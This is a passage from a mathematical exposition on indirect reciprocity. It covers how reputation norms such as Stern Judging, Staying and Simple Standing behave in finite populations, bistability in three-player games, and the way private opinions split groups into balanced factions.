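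This closeness over a fixed period doesn't require a stable equilibrium. If the equation has several equilibria, the finite population follows the path from its own starting point. The closeness doesn't last forever, because an unlikely run of errors will eventually take even a large population far from equilibrium. Benaïm and Weibull show that the average wait before a population leaves the neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium grows at least exponentially with N. Such excursions can be very rare even in a small population. In the group of ten under Stern Judging, all ten people have bad reputations in about one game out of 380 billion.

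They prove that, in the long run, a large population spends almost all its time near the states to which the differential equation keeps returning, such as equilibria and cycles. So if one equilibrium attracts every starting point, the stationary distribution must concentrate there. Local stability doesn't guarantee this, because the population might spend most of its time near another equilibrium or a cycle. If there are two stable levels, as can occur in the group games of *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, a finite population subject to errors would occasionally switch between them.

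Benaïm and Weibull also give a condition for deciding between several stable equilibria or cycles. They assign each path that departs from the differential equation a rate, which measures how quickly the path becomes improbable as N grows. Suppose every path out of the region that leads to one equilibrium has a higher rate than the lowest-rate path to that equilibrium from any point outside the region. Then a large population will spend nearly all its time near that equilibrium.

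Under public assessment, each of the four norms other than Staying has one equilibrium that attracts populations from every starting state, so finite populations concentrate around it as N grows, provided the error rates stay fixed. If the error rates shrink in proportion to 1/N, a population under Scoring or Shunning remains widely spread however large it becomes.

### Two stationary distributions under Staying

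For the long-run distribution to be unique, Benaïm and Weibull require every change of type to have a positive probability in every state. The Staying norm violates this condition. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed this norm for observers who prefer not to judge how someone treats a bad person.

Suppose again that the donor and the recipient are always different people. A verdict now requires a good recipient, so the probabilities of a step up and a step down are

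U_k = s · k(N − k)/[N(N − 1)],

D_k = (1 − s) · k(k − 1)/[N(N − 1)].

If nobody is good, U_0 is zero and everyone stays bad. D_1 is also zero, because the last good person can lose their reputation only as the donor to a good recipient, and nobody else is good. The population therefore never leaves or enters the all-bad state, whatever the mix of strategies.

For k of at least 1, the balance between steps up and steps down gives

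π_(k+1)/π_k = U_k/D_(k+1) = (N − k)/(k + 1) · s/(1 − s).

The number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s follows the binomial distribution, whose successive probabilities have exactly this ratio. The long-run probabilities are therefore binomial, except that the case of no heads is impossible:

π_k = C(N, k) s^k (1 − s)^(N − k) / [1 − (1 − s)^N], for k = 1, …, N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N.

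A population of two is enough to check the formula. With s = 0.905, the number of good people rises from one to two with probability s/2 = 0.4525 per game and falls from two to one with probability 1 − s = 0.095. The pair therefore spends 0.095/(0.095 + 0.4525), or 17.4%, of its time with one good person. The formula gives the same result, 2s(1 − s)/[1 − (1 − s)²] = 17.4%.

Staying thus has two stationary distributions, one entirely on the all-bad state and one on all the other states. (Any weighted average of the two is also stationary.) The initial reputations determine which one applies, even though errors occur. A population that starts with no good person stays all bad, while one that starts with at least one good person converges to the binomial distribution, whose mean share of good reputations is very nearly s. This agrees with the infinite model, where that share approaches s from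 every positive starting value.

The result depends on two details that a modeller might consider harmless. One is the way of drawing pairs. If the model draws donor and recipient independently, it sometimes draws the same person twice. The last good person can then fail to "help" themselves and become bad, after which the all-bad state is permanent. The probabilities become

U_k = s · k(N − k)/N² and D_k = (1 − s) · k²/N².

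Before the collapse, the population has exactly one good person for a fraction of about N²s²(1 − s)^(N − 1) of the time. The chance of collapse from there is (1 − s)/N² per game. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate, so the average wait is about

1/[s²(1 − s)^N] games.

When both error rates are 5%, each additional person makes the wait until everyone is bad about ten times as long. If everyone starts out good, the exact average wait is about 1,600 games for three people, 167,000 for five and 21 billion for ten. A simulation might show this collapse with three people but almost certainly wouldn't with ten, even though the only stationary distribution in both cases is the one in which everyone is bad.

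Whether the stationary distribution is unique also depends on whether errors can occur when an observer leaves a reputation unchanged. Sasaki and colleagues distinguish Staying, under which the observer doesn't assess the donor, from L7 of the leading eight, under which the observer assigns the old reputation anew. Glynatsi and colleagues apply assessment errors to every assignment, including this one. A bad donor who meets a bad recipient then becomes good with probability e, the error rate. The all-bad state therefore lasts 20 games on average when e is 5%, and the stationary distribution is unique again.

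### Cooperation in small-scale societies

The cooperation rate of a small population also depends on which strategies people adopt. Santos and colleagues studied how both reputations and strategies change in populations of 5 to 130 people, a range that includes typical hunter-gatherer communities. They compared all 16 norms that judge a donor by the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Only ten of these norms are distinct, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" turns some into others.

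People in this model can be unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, Discriminators or "paradoxical Discriminators", who help the bad and refuse the good. A new strategy appears only when everyone has the same one, so at most two are present at a time, and the population is nearly always uniform. For each possible split between two strategies, Santos and colleagues calculate the stationary distribution of the number of good people with each strategy, and use it to work out average payoffs. People tend to imitate those who earn more. The "cooperation index" is the long-run share of games in which the donor helps.

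In the main comparison, the benefit of help is five times its cost. Intended help fails 8% of the time, and observers assigning the wrong reputation and people misremembering one each happen 1% of the time. Stern Judging produced the most cooperation at every population size. Simple Standing produced less in small populations but approached Stern Judging in large ones. Shunning and Scoring did worse, and most of the remaining norms produced almost no cooperation.

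We can separate the effect of reputations from that of strategies by applying the formulas of Santos and colleagues to a population of only Discriminators.

| Norm | People in good standing | Games in which the donor helps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 91% | 83% |
| Stern Judging | 90% | 82% |
| Scoring | 16% | 16% |
| Shunning | 9% | 9% |

These averages are the same for every population size because the verdict doesn't depend on the donor's previous reputation. The same argument applies to the other three uniform populations. If the population is nearly always uniform, size affects the cooperation index only by changing how much time the population spends with each strategy.

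Random fluctuations in reputations don't affect average payoffs either. In Santos and colleagues' formulas, payoffs are linear in the numbers of good people, so average payoffs depend only on the average numbers. In mixed populations, these averages depend slightly on N because nobody can be their own recipient. Otherwise, population size matters when people imitate strategies, because chance can help a strategy spread even if it earns less.

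Discriminators cooperate almost equally often under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but small populations under Simple Standing often move from unconditional cooperation, or from paradoxical discrimination, to unconditional defection. Under Stern Judging, a population of 50 spends about half its time with everyone a Discriminator and half with everyone a paradoxical Discriminator. In the second case, nearly everyone has the label "bad", and people help each other because of it. Donors help in 82% of games in both cases.

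Under Shunning, by contrast, Discriminators resist every rival strategy at all the population sizes studied, but most of them are in bad standing and so receive little help. Cooperation is low because of these bad reputations, and it would be just as low in an infinite population of Discriminators.

Santos and colleagues also ran simulations in which strategies could change before reputations had settled, and their results held over a wide range of speeds of strategy change relative to reputation change. In a follow-up with 50 people, *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates*, Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2016) varied how often people tried random strategies while reputations kept changing. More frequent experimentation increased cooperation under Scoring and Simple Standing and reduced it under Stern Judging and Shunning, but Stern Judging and Simple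 Standing remained the two most cooperative norms.

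## Norms and games with two stable reputation levels

Two populations that use the same norm and make the same errors can settle at different reputation levels even if both are infinitely large. So when small populations settle at different levels, their size isn't necessarily the cause. Under public assessment, whether two stable levels are possible depends on how many people's reputations enter into each verdict.

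### Why two-person games have one stable level

Suppose that everyone follows the same strategy. Let G₁ be the chance that a good donor comes out good after meeting a good recipient, and G₀ the same chance after meeting a bad one. B₁ and B₀ are the corresponding chances for a bad donor. Then

dg/dt = g[gG₁ + (1 − g)G₀] + (1 − g)[gB₁ + (1 − g)B₀] − g.

This is the same quadratic as before. If errors can overturn any verdict, it is positive at g = 0 and negative at g = 1, so it has one root in between. The argument covers third-order norms, because the verdict may depend on the donor's own reputation. It also holds when norms assign a good reputation with some intermediate probability, as Glynatsi and colleagues allow.

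For example, under Judging, a third-order norm, the rate of change is 0.05 + 0.755g − 0.9g² when both error rates are 5%. Its roots are 0.90 and −0.06, and only 0.90 can be a share of the population.

Removing the errors doesn't create a second stable level either. Two stable levels must have an unstable one between them, from which the population moves up or down. That would require three roots, and a quadratic has at most two.

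The equilibrium is still unique when recipients also receive a new reputation after each game, as in *The Other Side of the Coin*.

### Three players and a cubic

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* replaces the donation game with a public goods game, in which three randomly chosen people each decide whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and the three share it equally. An observer then judges each player by their action, their own reputation and the number of co-players with good reputations, and everyone adopts that judgment.

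A player now has two co-players, so the rate of change of g contains products of three reputations and is cubic in g. With errors, it is still positive at g = 0 and negative at g = 1, but it can cross zero once or three times in between. If it crosses three times, the population is bistable, with the outer two levels stable and the middle one a tipping point.

The following norm is an example. The table shows what each player does and which reputation the player then deserves.

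| Good co-players | Good player | Bad player |
|---|---|---|
| two | contributes, stays good | contributes, becomes good |
| one | withholds, stays good | withholds, stays bad |
| none | withholds, becomes bad | withholds, stays bad |

A player comes out good exactly when at least two of the three people in the group are good. The chance of this is 3g² − 2g³. If contributions never fail and observers err with probability e in either direction,

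dg/dt = e + (1 − 2e)(3g² − 2g³) − g.

For e = 2%, the stable levels are 0.02 and 0.98, and the tipping point is 0.5. The two levels exist for any e below 1/6. If intended contributions also fail 2% of the time, the upper level drops to 0.96 and the tipping point rises to 0.51.

### Why bad reputations can persist

The study searched all 262,144 pairs of a three-player norm and a strategy for those that sustain cooperation and resist every rival strategy. The 128 most successful pairs follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both co-players are good, and a good player may withhold when exactly one co-player is bad.

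Of these 128 pairs, 12 are bistable. The principle fixes five of the norm's twelve verdicts, and the other seven are free. The free verdicts mostly concern groups with several bad members. Such groups hardly ever form when nearly everyone is good, so these verdicts have little effect on which strategies succeed, but they determine whether a population can recover once most people are bad.

Barring assessment errors, a bad player with two bad co-players stays bad in all 12 pairs, whatever they do. In eight of the pairs, a bad player can recover only when both co-players are good, which is very rare when there are few good people. In the other four, a bad player can also recover by contributing when only one co-player is good. With the study's assessment errors, these four pairs have two stable levels only when intended contributions fail roughly half to two thirds of the time.

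The effect of errors is easiest to see if we change one verdict in the table, so that a good player who withholds from two bad co-players stays good. Let e_G be the chance that an observer mistakenly assigns a good reputation, e_B the chance of a mistaken bad one, and a the chance that an intended contribution fails. When g is small, the equation is approximately

dg/dt = e_G − (e_B + e_G)g + (1 − a)g².

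Good people lose their reputation at a rate proportional to g, while bad people recover at a rate proportional to g². At low g the losses are larger, so g falls until mistaken good verdicts offset them. In the study's main example, e_G is 0.01% and e_B is 5%. If a is 2%, the full equation has stable levels at g = 0.002 and g = 0.92, with a tipping point at g = 0.055.

If contributions in this population gradually become less reliable, the upper reputation level falls from 0.92 to about 0.23 as a rises to 54%. It then merges with the tipping point and disappears, and the population's reputation level drops to about 0.002. Making contributions reliable again doesn't return the population to the upper level, because the lower level exists even at a = 0. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis.

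More frequent mistakes in people's favour would allow the population to recover. With e_B still at 5% and a at 2%, the lower level disappears once e_G exceeds about 0.07%. The study found no bistability under this norm at any value of a when the ratio of e_B to e_G was 20 or less. It also concludes that two stable levels appear only when mistaken bad verdicts are much more common than mistaken good ones. That is too general, because the norm in the table is also one of the 12 and is bistable with equal error rates.

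Four-player games can be bistable for the same reason. In general, a game with n players leads to a polynomial of degree n, so larger groups can have more stable levels.

### Can third-order norms have two levels?

Morsky and colleagues mention an unpublished finding that some third-order norms are bistable. This seems to contradict the quadratic argument, which assumes public assessment and a single strategy. They don't describe the model behind the finding, so we can't tell whether it makes the same assumptions.

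If the population contains several strategies, each strategy has its own share of good people. With two strategies, the equilibrium condition becomes a cubic in g. A cubic allows two stable levels, but this doesn't prove that any norm produces them.

Opinions might also be private. Under a third-order norm, the donor may then consult their own opinions of both players, while the observer judges by two opinions that may differ. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) gives equations for public opinions and for opinions shared only within groups. The public equation is the familiar quadratic, but the one for separate groups contains products of up to four fractions.

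Numerical evidence indicates that private opinions can change the number of equilibrium reputation levels. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, approximated an infinite population by two numbers, the share of good opinions and the chance that two people agree about a third person. They examined 171 strategies, each combining a way of judging with a way of acting, and found more than one equilibrium for three of them. The norm Judging is one of the three, though only at very low error rates. It has a single level under public assessment.

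The evidence is limited because some of these equilibria may be unstable. Krellner and Han also simulated groups of 100 people in which everyone observed every game. In about 3% of the cases with conditional cooperators, average reputations differed by more than 0.1 between runs with the same settings. These differences could mean that there were several stable levels, or that the groups were still changing slowly when the simulation stopped.

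The disagreement might also be partly about terminology, since Morsky and colleagues count orders from zero. If they do so consistently, a norm that uses the donor's previous reputation is second order, and a third-order norm uses some further information. If that information is another person's reputation, the equation is again cubic, even with public assessment and one strategy.

### Switching between levels in a finite population

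Consider again the norm in the table, now with N people. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that each game changes only one player's reputation. The number of good people, k, then follows a random walk like the one for two-person games. If contributions never fail, the chances of a step up and a step down are

U_k = (N − k)/N · [e + (1 − 2e) · k(k − 1)/((N − 1)(N − 2))],

D_k = k/N · [e + (1 − 2e) · (N − k)(N − k − 1)/((N − 1)(N − 2))].

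Errors make every step possible, so there is only one stationary distribution, but it has two peaks. With 21 people and e = 2%, the group spends 98% of its time with at most two or at least 19 good people. In the long run, exactly half the people are good on average, yet the group has ten or eleven good people in only about one game out of 31,000.

The next table shows how long a group that starts all good takes, on average, until most of its members are bad.

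| People | Games | Turns per person |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20,000 | 1,800 |
| 21 | 830,000 | 39,000 |
| 31 | 29 million | 940,000 |

Adding ten people to the group multiplies the number of turns per person by more than 20. To reach the tipping point, the group needs a run of chance steps against the usual direction of change. At each value of k, the odds against a further step down depend mainly on the share k/N. A larger group has to take more such steps, so the chance of completing them all shrinks exponentially with N. For this norm, the number of turns per person grows roughly as exp(0.32N) and exceeds 10¹⁵ for 100 people.

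Two peaks can appear in a small group even when there aren't two stable levels. Under Scoring with rare errors, a group of ten spends most of its time with everyone good or everyone bad, but those peaks disappear in a large enough population. Under the three-player norm, the two peaks become sharper as N grows.

Populations seldom spend equal time near the two levels. If contributions fail 2% of the time, a group of 21 spends only about 7% of its time near the upper level, and this share shrinks exponentially with N. In the very long run, a large population is therefore almost always near the lower level, but one that starts with everyone in good standing will stay near the upper level for longer than any realistic period. The stationary distribution is then a poor guide to the payoffs that people compare when they choose strategies, and the starting reputations are a much better guide.

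Small size can also help a population recover. Under the modified norm, with the study's assessment errors and a at 2%, the tipping point is only 5.5%. A population of 100 that starts with all bad reputations needs a handful of good ones at the same time to pass that point. It reaches the upper level after about 70,000 turns per person on average, while a population of 1,000 would need trillions.

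## Private opinions without errors: a population that splits in two

In three-player games, the starting reputations can decide the level at which a population settles. The same can happen in the ordinary donation game when opinions are private. Oishi and colleagues showed this in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* for a complete graph, where everyone knows everyone. In their model, everyone observes every game and nobody makes errors. Each initial opinion, including each person's opinion of themselves, is independently good with probability q.

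Under Stern Judging, a large population of this kind splits into two groups, with sizes in the ratio q to 1 − q. People help members of their own group and refuse everyone in the other.

### How one pattern of opinions takes over

As with Dana and Ravi, the donor's new column in the opinion matrix is a copy of the recipient's, with every sign reversed if the donor refuses to help. If a column and its reversal count as the same pattern, each game replaces one copy of the donor's old pattern with one of the recipient's. No game creates a new pattern, and a pattern that loses its last copy never returns, so the number of different patterns can fall but never rise.

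The number of distinct columns, counting a column and its reversal as the same, must eventually fall to one. If everyone else takes one turn as donor to the same person, whoever that person is, then after these N − 1 games every column is a copy or a reversal of a single column. This run of games can happen from any configuration, so if the population plays long enough, it or another run with the same effect will occur.

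The following example has four people. Each cell lists the opinions held by Ann, Ben, Eva and Tom, in that order, about the person named at the top.

| Game | About Ann | About Ben | About Eva | About Tom | Patterns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + + − + | + + + − | − + + + | + + − − | 4 |
| 1. Ann helps Tom | + + − − | + + + − | − + + + | + + − − | 3 |
| 2. Eva refuses Tom | + + − − | + + + − | − − + + | + + − − | 2 |
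| 3. Tom refuses Ben | + + − − | + + + − | − − + + | − − − + | 2 |
| 4. Ben helps Ann | + + − − | + + − − | − − + + | − − − + | 2 |
| 5. Tom helps Eva | + + − − | + + − − | − − + + | − − + + | 1 |

After the fifth game, Ann and Ben like each other, Eva and Tom like each other, and nobody likes anyone in the other pair. No later game changes these opinions. If Ann refuses Eva, for example, Ann's new column is the reverse of Eva's, which matches her current column.

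The signs always turn out this way because donors, like Dana, come to think well of themselves whatever they thought of the recipient. Once only one pattern is left, each donor's column has the sign that makes the donor's own entry positive, so everyone on the donor's side of the pattern regards the donor as good and everyone on the other side as bad.

### Who ends up with whom

In the example, the opening column of opinions about Tom survives as the final split. Ann and Ben, who regarded him as good at the start, form one group, and Eva and Tom himself, who regarded him as bad, form the other. Tom is now enemies with the two people who initially liked him.

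In general, the final groups are the two sides of the opening disagreement about one person. Donors and recipients are drawn regardless of what people think, so each of the N opening columns is equally likely to survive. If the column about Ann, Ben or Eva had survived instead, the four people would have split three to one, with Eva, Tom or Ann alone, respectively. The population can reach paradise, where everyone likes everyone, only if there was someone whom everyone liked or everyone disliked at the start.

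This also determines how much the group sizes vary. An opening column consists of N independent opinions, each good with probability q, so the number of people on its good side follows a binomial distribution with mean qN. Oishi and colleagues assume a large population and neglect the variation around this mean. Isagozawa, Shirakura and Tanabe (2016), in *Instability of group formation through indirect reciprocity under imperfect information and implementation error*, say the result holds for any population size, but in small populations the ratio q to 1 − q is only an average. With ten people and q = 0.8, the chance of an eight-to-two split is 30%, the chance of nine to one is 27%, and the chance that all ten end up together is 11%. With 100 people, the larger group has about 80 members, with a standard deviation of four, and the chance of paradise is negligible.

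Simulations agree with the binomial distribution. In *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs*, Bae and colleagues ran 200 error-free populations of each size N from random initial opinions. The difference between the two group sizes, as a share of N, shrank in proportion to 1/√N, as expected if a coin toss decided each person's side.

### How long the split takes

A standard argument about copying gives the average time until all columns descend from one. Follow the columns backwards through the games. The donor's column comes from the recipient's, and every other column comes from itself. Suppose that the present columns go back to k different ancestors at some earlier moment. One game further back, two of these ancestors merge into one if they are the donor's and the recipient's columns in that game, which has probability k(k − 1)/[N(N − 1)]. The average wait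 for this is

N(N − 1)/[k(k − 1)] games.

The number of ancestors has to fall from N to 1, so one adds these waits for every k from 2 to N. Since 1/[k(k − 1)] equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, nearly all the terms cancel, and the total is

N(N − 1)(1 − 1/N) = (N − 1)².

The draws are independent, so a sequence of games is as likely as its reverse, and the answer also holds forwards in time. The answer assumes that donor and recipient are always different people. If a model sometimes draws the same person for both roles, as Bae and colleagues' model does, nothing is copied in those games and the average rises to N(N − 1).

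| People | Games until all columns descend from one | Turns as donor per person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 9,801 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 998,001 | 998 |

Opinions sometimes freeze earlier because two opening columns may have the same pattern, which is common in groups as small as four. Opinions can also freeze slightly later if the surviving column belongs to someone who has not yet been a donor and thinks badly of themselves, because that person has to play once more before every sign is right.

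When opinions are private, the number of turns per person needed before opinions stop changing grows in proportion to the population. A population of 1,000 needs almost 1,000 turns per person. With public assessment, about four turns per person were enough for reputations to come close to equilibrium in a population of any size.

### A final level that depends on the start

Two people end up in the same group if they had the same opening opinion of the person whose column survives. Both opinions were good with probability q² and both bad with probability (1 − q)². Leaving out people's opinions of themselves, the average final share of good opinions is therefore

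q² + (1 − q)².

This result is exact for every population size. If q is 0.8, the final share is 0.68. In the infinite-population model, by contrast, the share for Discriminators under private Stern Judging converges to 1/2 from any initial value, so the two results agree only if q is 1/2.

A population with q = 0.2 also ends at 0.68. If most people start out disliking each other, most pairs agree about whom they dislike. Under Stern Judging, two people who agree about a recipient each approve of how the other treats that recipient. So the final level depends on how much people agree at the start, not on whether they think well of one another.

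The average share reaches this level long before opinions freeze. An observer regards a donor as good after a game exactly when the two agree about the recipient, and this has probability q² + (1 − q)² from the donor's first turn onwards. With q = 0.8, the expected share of good opinions after t games is

0.68 + 0.12(1 − 1/N)^t.

In a population of 100, the share of good opinions falls to 0.686 after three turns per person, but all the columns descend from a single column only after about 98 turns per person. Someone who recorded only the share of good opinions would conclude that reputations had settled after a few turns each, even though many individual opinions were still changing.

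### Which assumption of the convergence proof is missing

Morsky and colleagues assume that both error rates are positive, and here both are zero. The absence of errors doesn't explain the result by itself, because the infinite-population model with independent opinions still goes to 1/2 without errors unless everyone starts out good. The small size of the population doesn't explain it either, since the average is 0.68 for both ten people and ten million.

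The remaining difference is in how people observe. Under the solitary observation that Morsky and colleagues assume, two people form their opinions of a donor after different games, with different recipients, so any connection between their opinions gradually disappears. In the complete graph, everyone revises their opinion of the donor after the same game, and two people agree about the donor exactly when they agree about the recipient. Copying therefore preserves the initial amount of agreement on average.

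The starting opinions matter permanently only if both assumptions fail. If people observe together but sometimes make mistakes, the errors slowly destroy the initial agreement, and the long-run average returns to 1/2.

### When defectors do better

The final split determines whether unconditional defectors can spread. Oishi and colleagues considered a population of Discriminators with a few players of another type. Two Discriminators meet within a group with probability q² + (1 − q)², so a Discriminator earns on average

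(b − c)[q² + (1 − q)²]

over one game as donor and one as recipient.

A defector who refuses a member of one group becomes bad in that group's opinion and good in the other's. With probability q the defector's last recipient came from the group of share q, which leaves a share 1 − q willing to help. With probability 1 − q it is the other way round. The defector therefore receives help with probability 2q(1 − q), never pays for it, and earns 2q(1 − q)b. Discriminators earn more if

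b/c > ½[1/(2q − 1)² + 1].

Unconditional cooperators don't change this threshold. They receive help as often as Discriminators do but give it in every game, so they always earn less.

The threshold is 1.28 at q = 0.9, so the benefit of help needs to be only slightly larger than its cost, but it rises to 13 at q = 0.6. It grows without limit as q approaches 1/2, and at q = 1/2 defectors win however large the benefit, as they do at the equilibrium of the infinite model.

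The same formula applies to a particular split if one replaces q with the actual share of one group. Chance therefore matters when q is near 1/2. In a population of 100 with q = 0.6, the split typically deviates from the average of 60 to 40 by five people. Discriminators resist defectors when b/c is above 6.1 if the population splits 65 to 35, but b/c must be above 50.5 if it splits 55 to 45. Cooperation can therefore survive in one population and fail in another that has the same norm and the same initial level of trust.

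### Why most rules lead to agreement

Oishi and colleagues also analyzed all 16 assessment rules that use the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. With Discriminators, everyone ends up holding the same opinion of each person under 12 of these rules.

All observers see the same action, so they can disagree about the donor only if they disagree about the recipient and the rule takes the recipient's reputation into account. Under Simple Standing, a donor who helps is good regardless of the recipient, so a single act of help makes everyone agree about the donor. If this donor is the recipient in a later interaction, observers also agree about the new donor, whether the new donor helps or refuses. Agreement can spread in this way, and once everyone agrees about everybody, no new disagreement can arise without errors.

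Disagreement can last only if the verdict depends on the recipient's reputation both when the donor helps and when the donor refuses. For each action, the verdict can either match the recipient's reputation or be its opposite, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules, including Stern Judging.

| Donor's column after helping | Donor's column after refusing | Final state among Discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| copy | reversed copy | two groups that help only their own members (Stern Judging) |
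| reversed copy | copy | two groups that help only each other's members |
| copy | copy | some people help everyone, the rest help nobody |
| reversed copy | reversed copy | two sets of people with opposite opinions, which keep changing |

All four preserve the division into two sets of people with opposite opinions, but only Stern Judging produces two groups that help only their own members. In the last row, the sets stay the same but individual reputations never stop changing, because each donor takes on the opposite of the recipient's current reputation.

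Agreement doesn't guarantee cooperation. Shunning is one of the 12 rules that lead to agreement, but a population of Discriminators under Shunning ends up agreeing that everyone is bad.

### Balance theory and the two-cluster theorem

Social psychologists had described the same two-group structure decades earlier. In the 1940s, Fritz Heider proposed that people find some combinations of likes and dislikes more comfortable than others. Among three people, a combination is balanced if all three relations are positive, or if one is positive and two are negative, as when two friends have a common enemy. Three mutual enemies are unbalanced, and so are three people when one is friends with the other two but those two dislike each other. Heider expected unbalanced relations to cause tension until somebody changed their mind.

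Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, extended this definition to groups of any size. They also covered relations that can differ by direction, and counted one-sided liking as unbalanced. They proved in their structure theorem that relations are balanced exactly when people can be divided into two sets, with only positive relations inside each set and only negative ones between them. One set may be empty, in which case all relations are positive, as in paradise.

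Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Positive and Negative Relationships*, give a short proof for a complete graph. They pick one person, then put that person and their friends in one set and that person's enemies in the other.

- Two of the person's friends must like each other, or the three would have exactly two positive relations.
- Two of the person's enemies must like each other, or the three would have none.
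- A friend and an enemy must dislike each other, or the three would again have exactly two.

These three cases cover every pair, so the two sets have the structure that the theorem requires.

The connection with Stern Judging follows from the update rule. An opinion stays the same if σ_od = σ_or · σ_dr, which is equivalent to

σ_od · σ_or · σ_dr = +1.

The product is +1 when the number of negative relations is even, which is Heider's condition for balance. In their 2021 study of networks, Oishi and colleagues list three conditions for all opinions to stop changing: everyone thinks well of themselves, every opinion is mutual, and every set of three people is balanced. Under Stern Judging, the absorbing states of a complete graph are therefore exactly the balanced configurations.

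A population of N people has 2^(N−1) possible final states, since each person can be on either side and swapping the sides changes nothing. Ten people have 512 possible final states, but without errors, a given starting matrix can lead to at most ten of them, one for each of its columns.

Stern Judging reaches balance more reliably than some models designed to reach it. Bae and colleagues describe earlier models in which one relation changes at a time to reduce the number of unbalanced triangles. These models can get stuck while some triangles are still unbalanced. Under Stern Judging, opinions keep changing until no unbalanced triangles remain, even though nobody is trying to reduce their number.

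### Norms that allow other divisions

Norms with the same balanced absorbing states can still lead to different outcomes. Bae and colleagues showed that L4 is the only other leading-eight norm with the same absorbing states as Stern Judging. But in their error-free simulations from random opinions, populations under L4 approached paradise as N grew, while those under Stern Judging split nearly in half. Under L4, an observer can keep a good opinion of someone who helps the observer's enemy, so the population can escape a division before it becomes complete.

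The Judging norm can produce more than two groups. The observer's previous opinion of the donor can affect the verdict, so the donor's new column need not copy or reverse the recipient's. Isagozawa and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 200 people who observed every game without error. The populations split into many groups that helped only their own members. Higher initial trust made large groups more likely, and the distribution of group sizes was almost the same for both population sizes.

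Bae, Shimada and Baek (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance*, proved that opinions under Judging stop changing exactly when they satisfy a weaker form of balance, which also permits three mutual enemies. People can then form any number of mutually hostile groups. In the extreme case, each group has one member and nobody helps anyone.

The same condition describes the absorbing states under Staying, so the all-bad state of the public model has a private counterpart in which everyone has a bad opinion of everyone else. Staying still tends to lead to paradise, much as L4 does. It differs from Judging only when a good donor helps a bad recipient, which is also the only case where L4 differs from Stern Judging.

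## Private opinions with rare errors: which divisions last

Under Stern Judging, a population without errors keeps the division it reaches forever, but rare errors make every division temporary. If errors are so rare that opinions always freeze again before the next one, the population spends nearly all its time in absorbing states and occasionally moves between them. In 2024, Bae and colleagues worked out how much time a population on a complete graph spends in each of these states under Stern Judging and L4. In their model, everyone observes every game, donors always do what they intend, and an error is one observer misjudging one donor.

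### One error moves at most one person

The next example uses Ann, Ben, Eva and Tom again, with Ann and Ben on one side and Eva and Tom on the other. Ann has just played, and Ben mistakenly judges her bad. The table shows one possible outcome. As before, each cell lists the opinions of Ann, Ben, Eva and Tom, in that order.

| Event | About Ann | About Ben | About Eva | About Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
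| Before the error | + + − − | + + − − | − − + + | − − + + |
| Ben misjudges Ann | + − − − | + + − − | − − + + | − − + + |
| Eva refuses Ann | + − − − | + + − − | − + + + | − − + + |
| Tom helps Eva | + − − − | + + − − | − + + + | − + + + |
| Ben refuses Ann | + − − − | − + + + | − + + + | − + + + |

Ben, who made the mistake, has joined Eva and Tom, leaving Ann alone. The person he misjudged has not changed sides.

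This holds in general because Stern Judging only copies and reverses columns. Before the error, all N columns have the same pattern. The error changes one entry in one column, an opinion held by the person who erred. There are now two patterns, which differ only in where they place that person. If the old pattern replaces the new one, the error has no lasting effect. If the new pattern replaces the old one, only the person who erred has switched sides.

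Each of the N columns is equally likely to be the one from which all later columns descend, so the new pattern spreads to every column with probability 1/N. Bae and colleagues use a different method to conclude that at most one person moves. They sort everyone into five blocks by their relations with the person who erred, then trace every possible sequence of events between the blocks.

After an error, opinions take on average

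(N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

games to freeze again, which is about 25 games for ten people and 513 for 100. The average is this low because most errors disappear quickly. An error that does move someone takes (N − 1)² games on average, as long as the original split.

These times determine how small the error rate e must be for errors to count as rare. All N observers judge every game, so an error occurs about once every 1/(Ne) games. For this interval to be much longer than (N − 1)² games, e has to be well below 1/N³. With 100 people, that means well under one wrong verdict in a million.

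### Why every division is equally likely

Under Stern Judging, each of the 2^(N−1) balanced configurations has the same long-run probability as the error rate approaches zero.

Bae and colleagues prove this with a symmetry of the update rule σ′_od = σ_or · σ_dr. Pick one person and reverse every opinion that this person holds of others and every opinion that others hold of this person, but leave the person's good opinion of themselves alone. Any sequence of games that was possible before is still possible afterwards, whichever role the chosen person has in a game:

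- As the donor, the person has a reversed opinion of the recipient and so takes the opposite action. The observers' new opinions of the donor are reversed too, as the rule requires.
- As the recipient, the person is now on the opposite side for both the donor and the observer. The two reversals cancel, and the verdict is the same as before.
- As an observer, the person has a reversed opinion of the recipient and therefore reaches the reversed verdict.

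A sequence can begin in paradise with an error by Ann and end with Ann alone against everyone else. Reversing all of Ann's relations turns it into a sequence that begins with Ann alone and ends in paradise. Both sequences need one error and the same draws of donors and recipients, so they are equally probable. The same argument applies to any other move of one person, so every move between two configurations is as likely as the move back. In the long run, the population therefore spends equal time in both. Any configuration can be reached from any other by moving one person at a time, so they all have the same long-run probability.

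With four people there are eight configurations. One is paradise, four have one person against three, and three have two against two. Paradise therefore has a probability of 1/8. With ten people, it is one configuration among 512:

| Sizes of the two groups | Number of configurations | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 (paradise) | 1 | 0.2% |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 45 | 8.8% |
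| 7 and 3 | 120 | 23.4% |
| 6 and 4 | 210 | 41.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 126 | 24.6% |

The population usually splits nearly in half because so many of the possible divisions are nearly even. In a population of ten, an exactly even split is less common than six against four, because swapping the two groups of five doesn't give a new configuration. No force moves people towards the smaller group, so Bae and colleagues call the split an effect of entropy.

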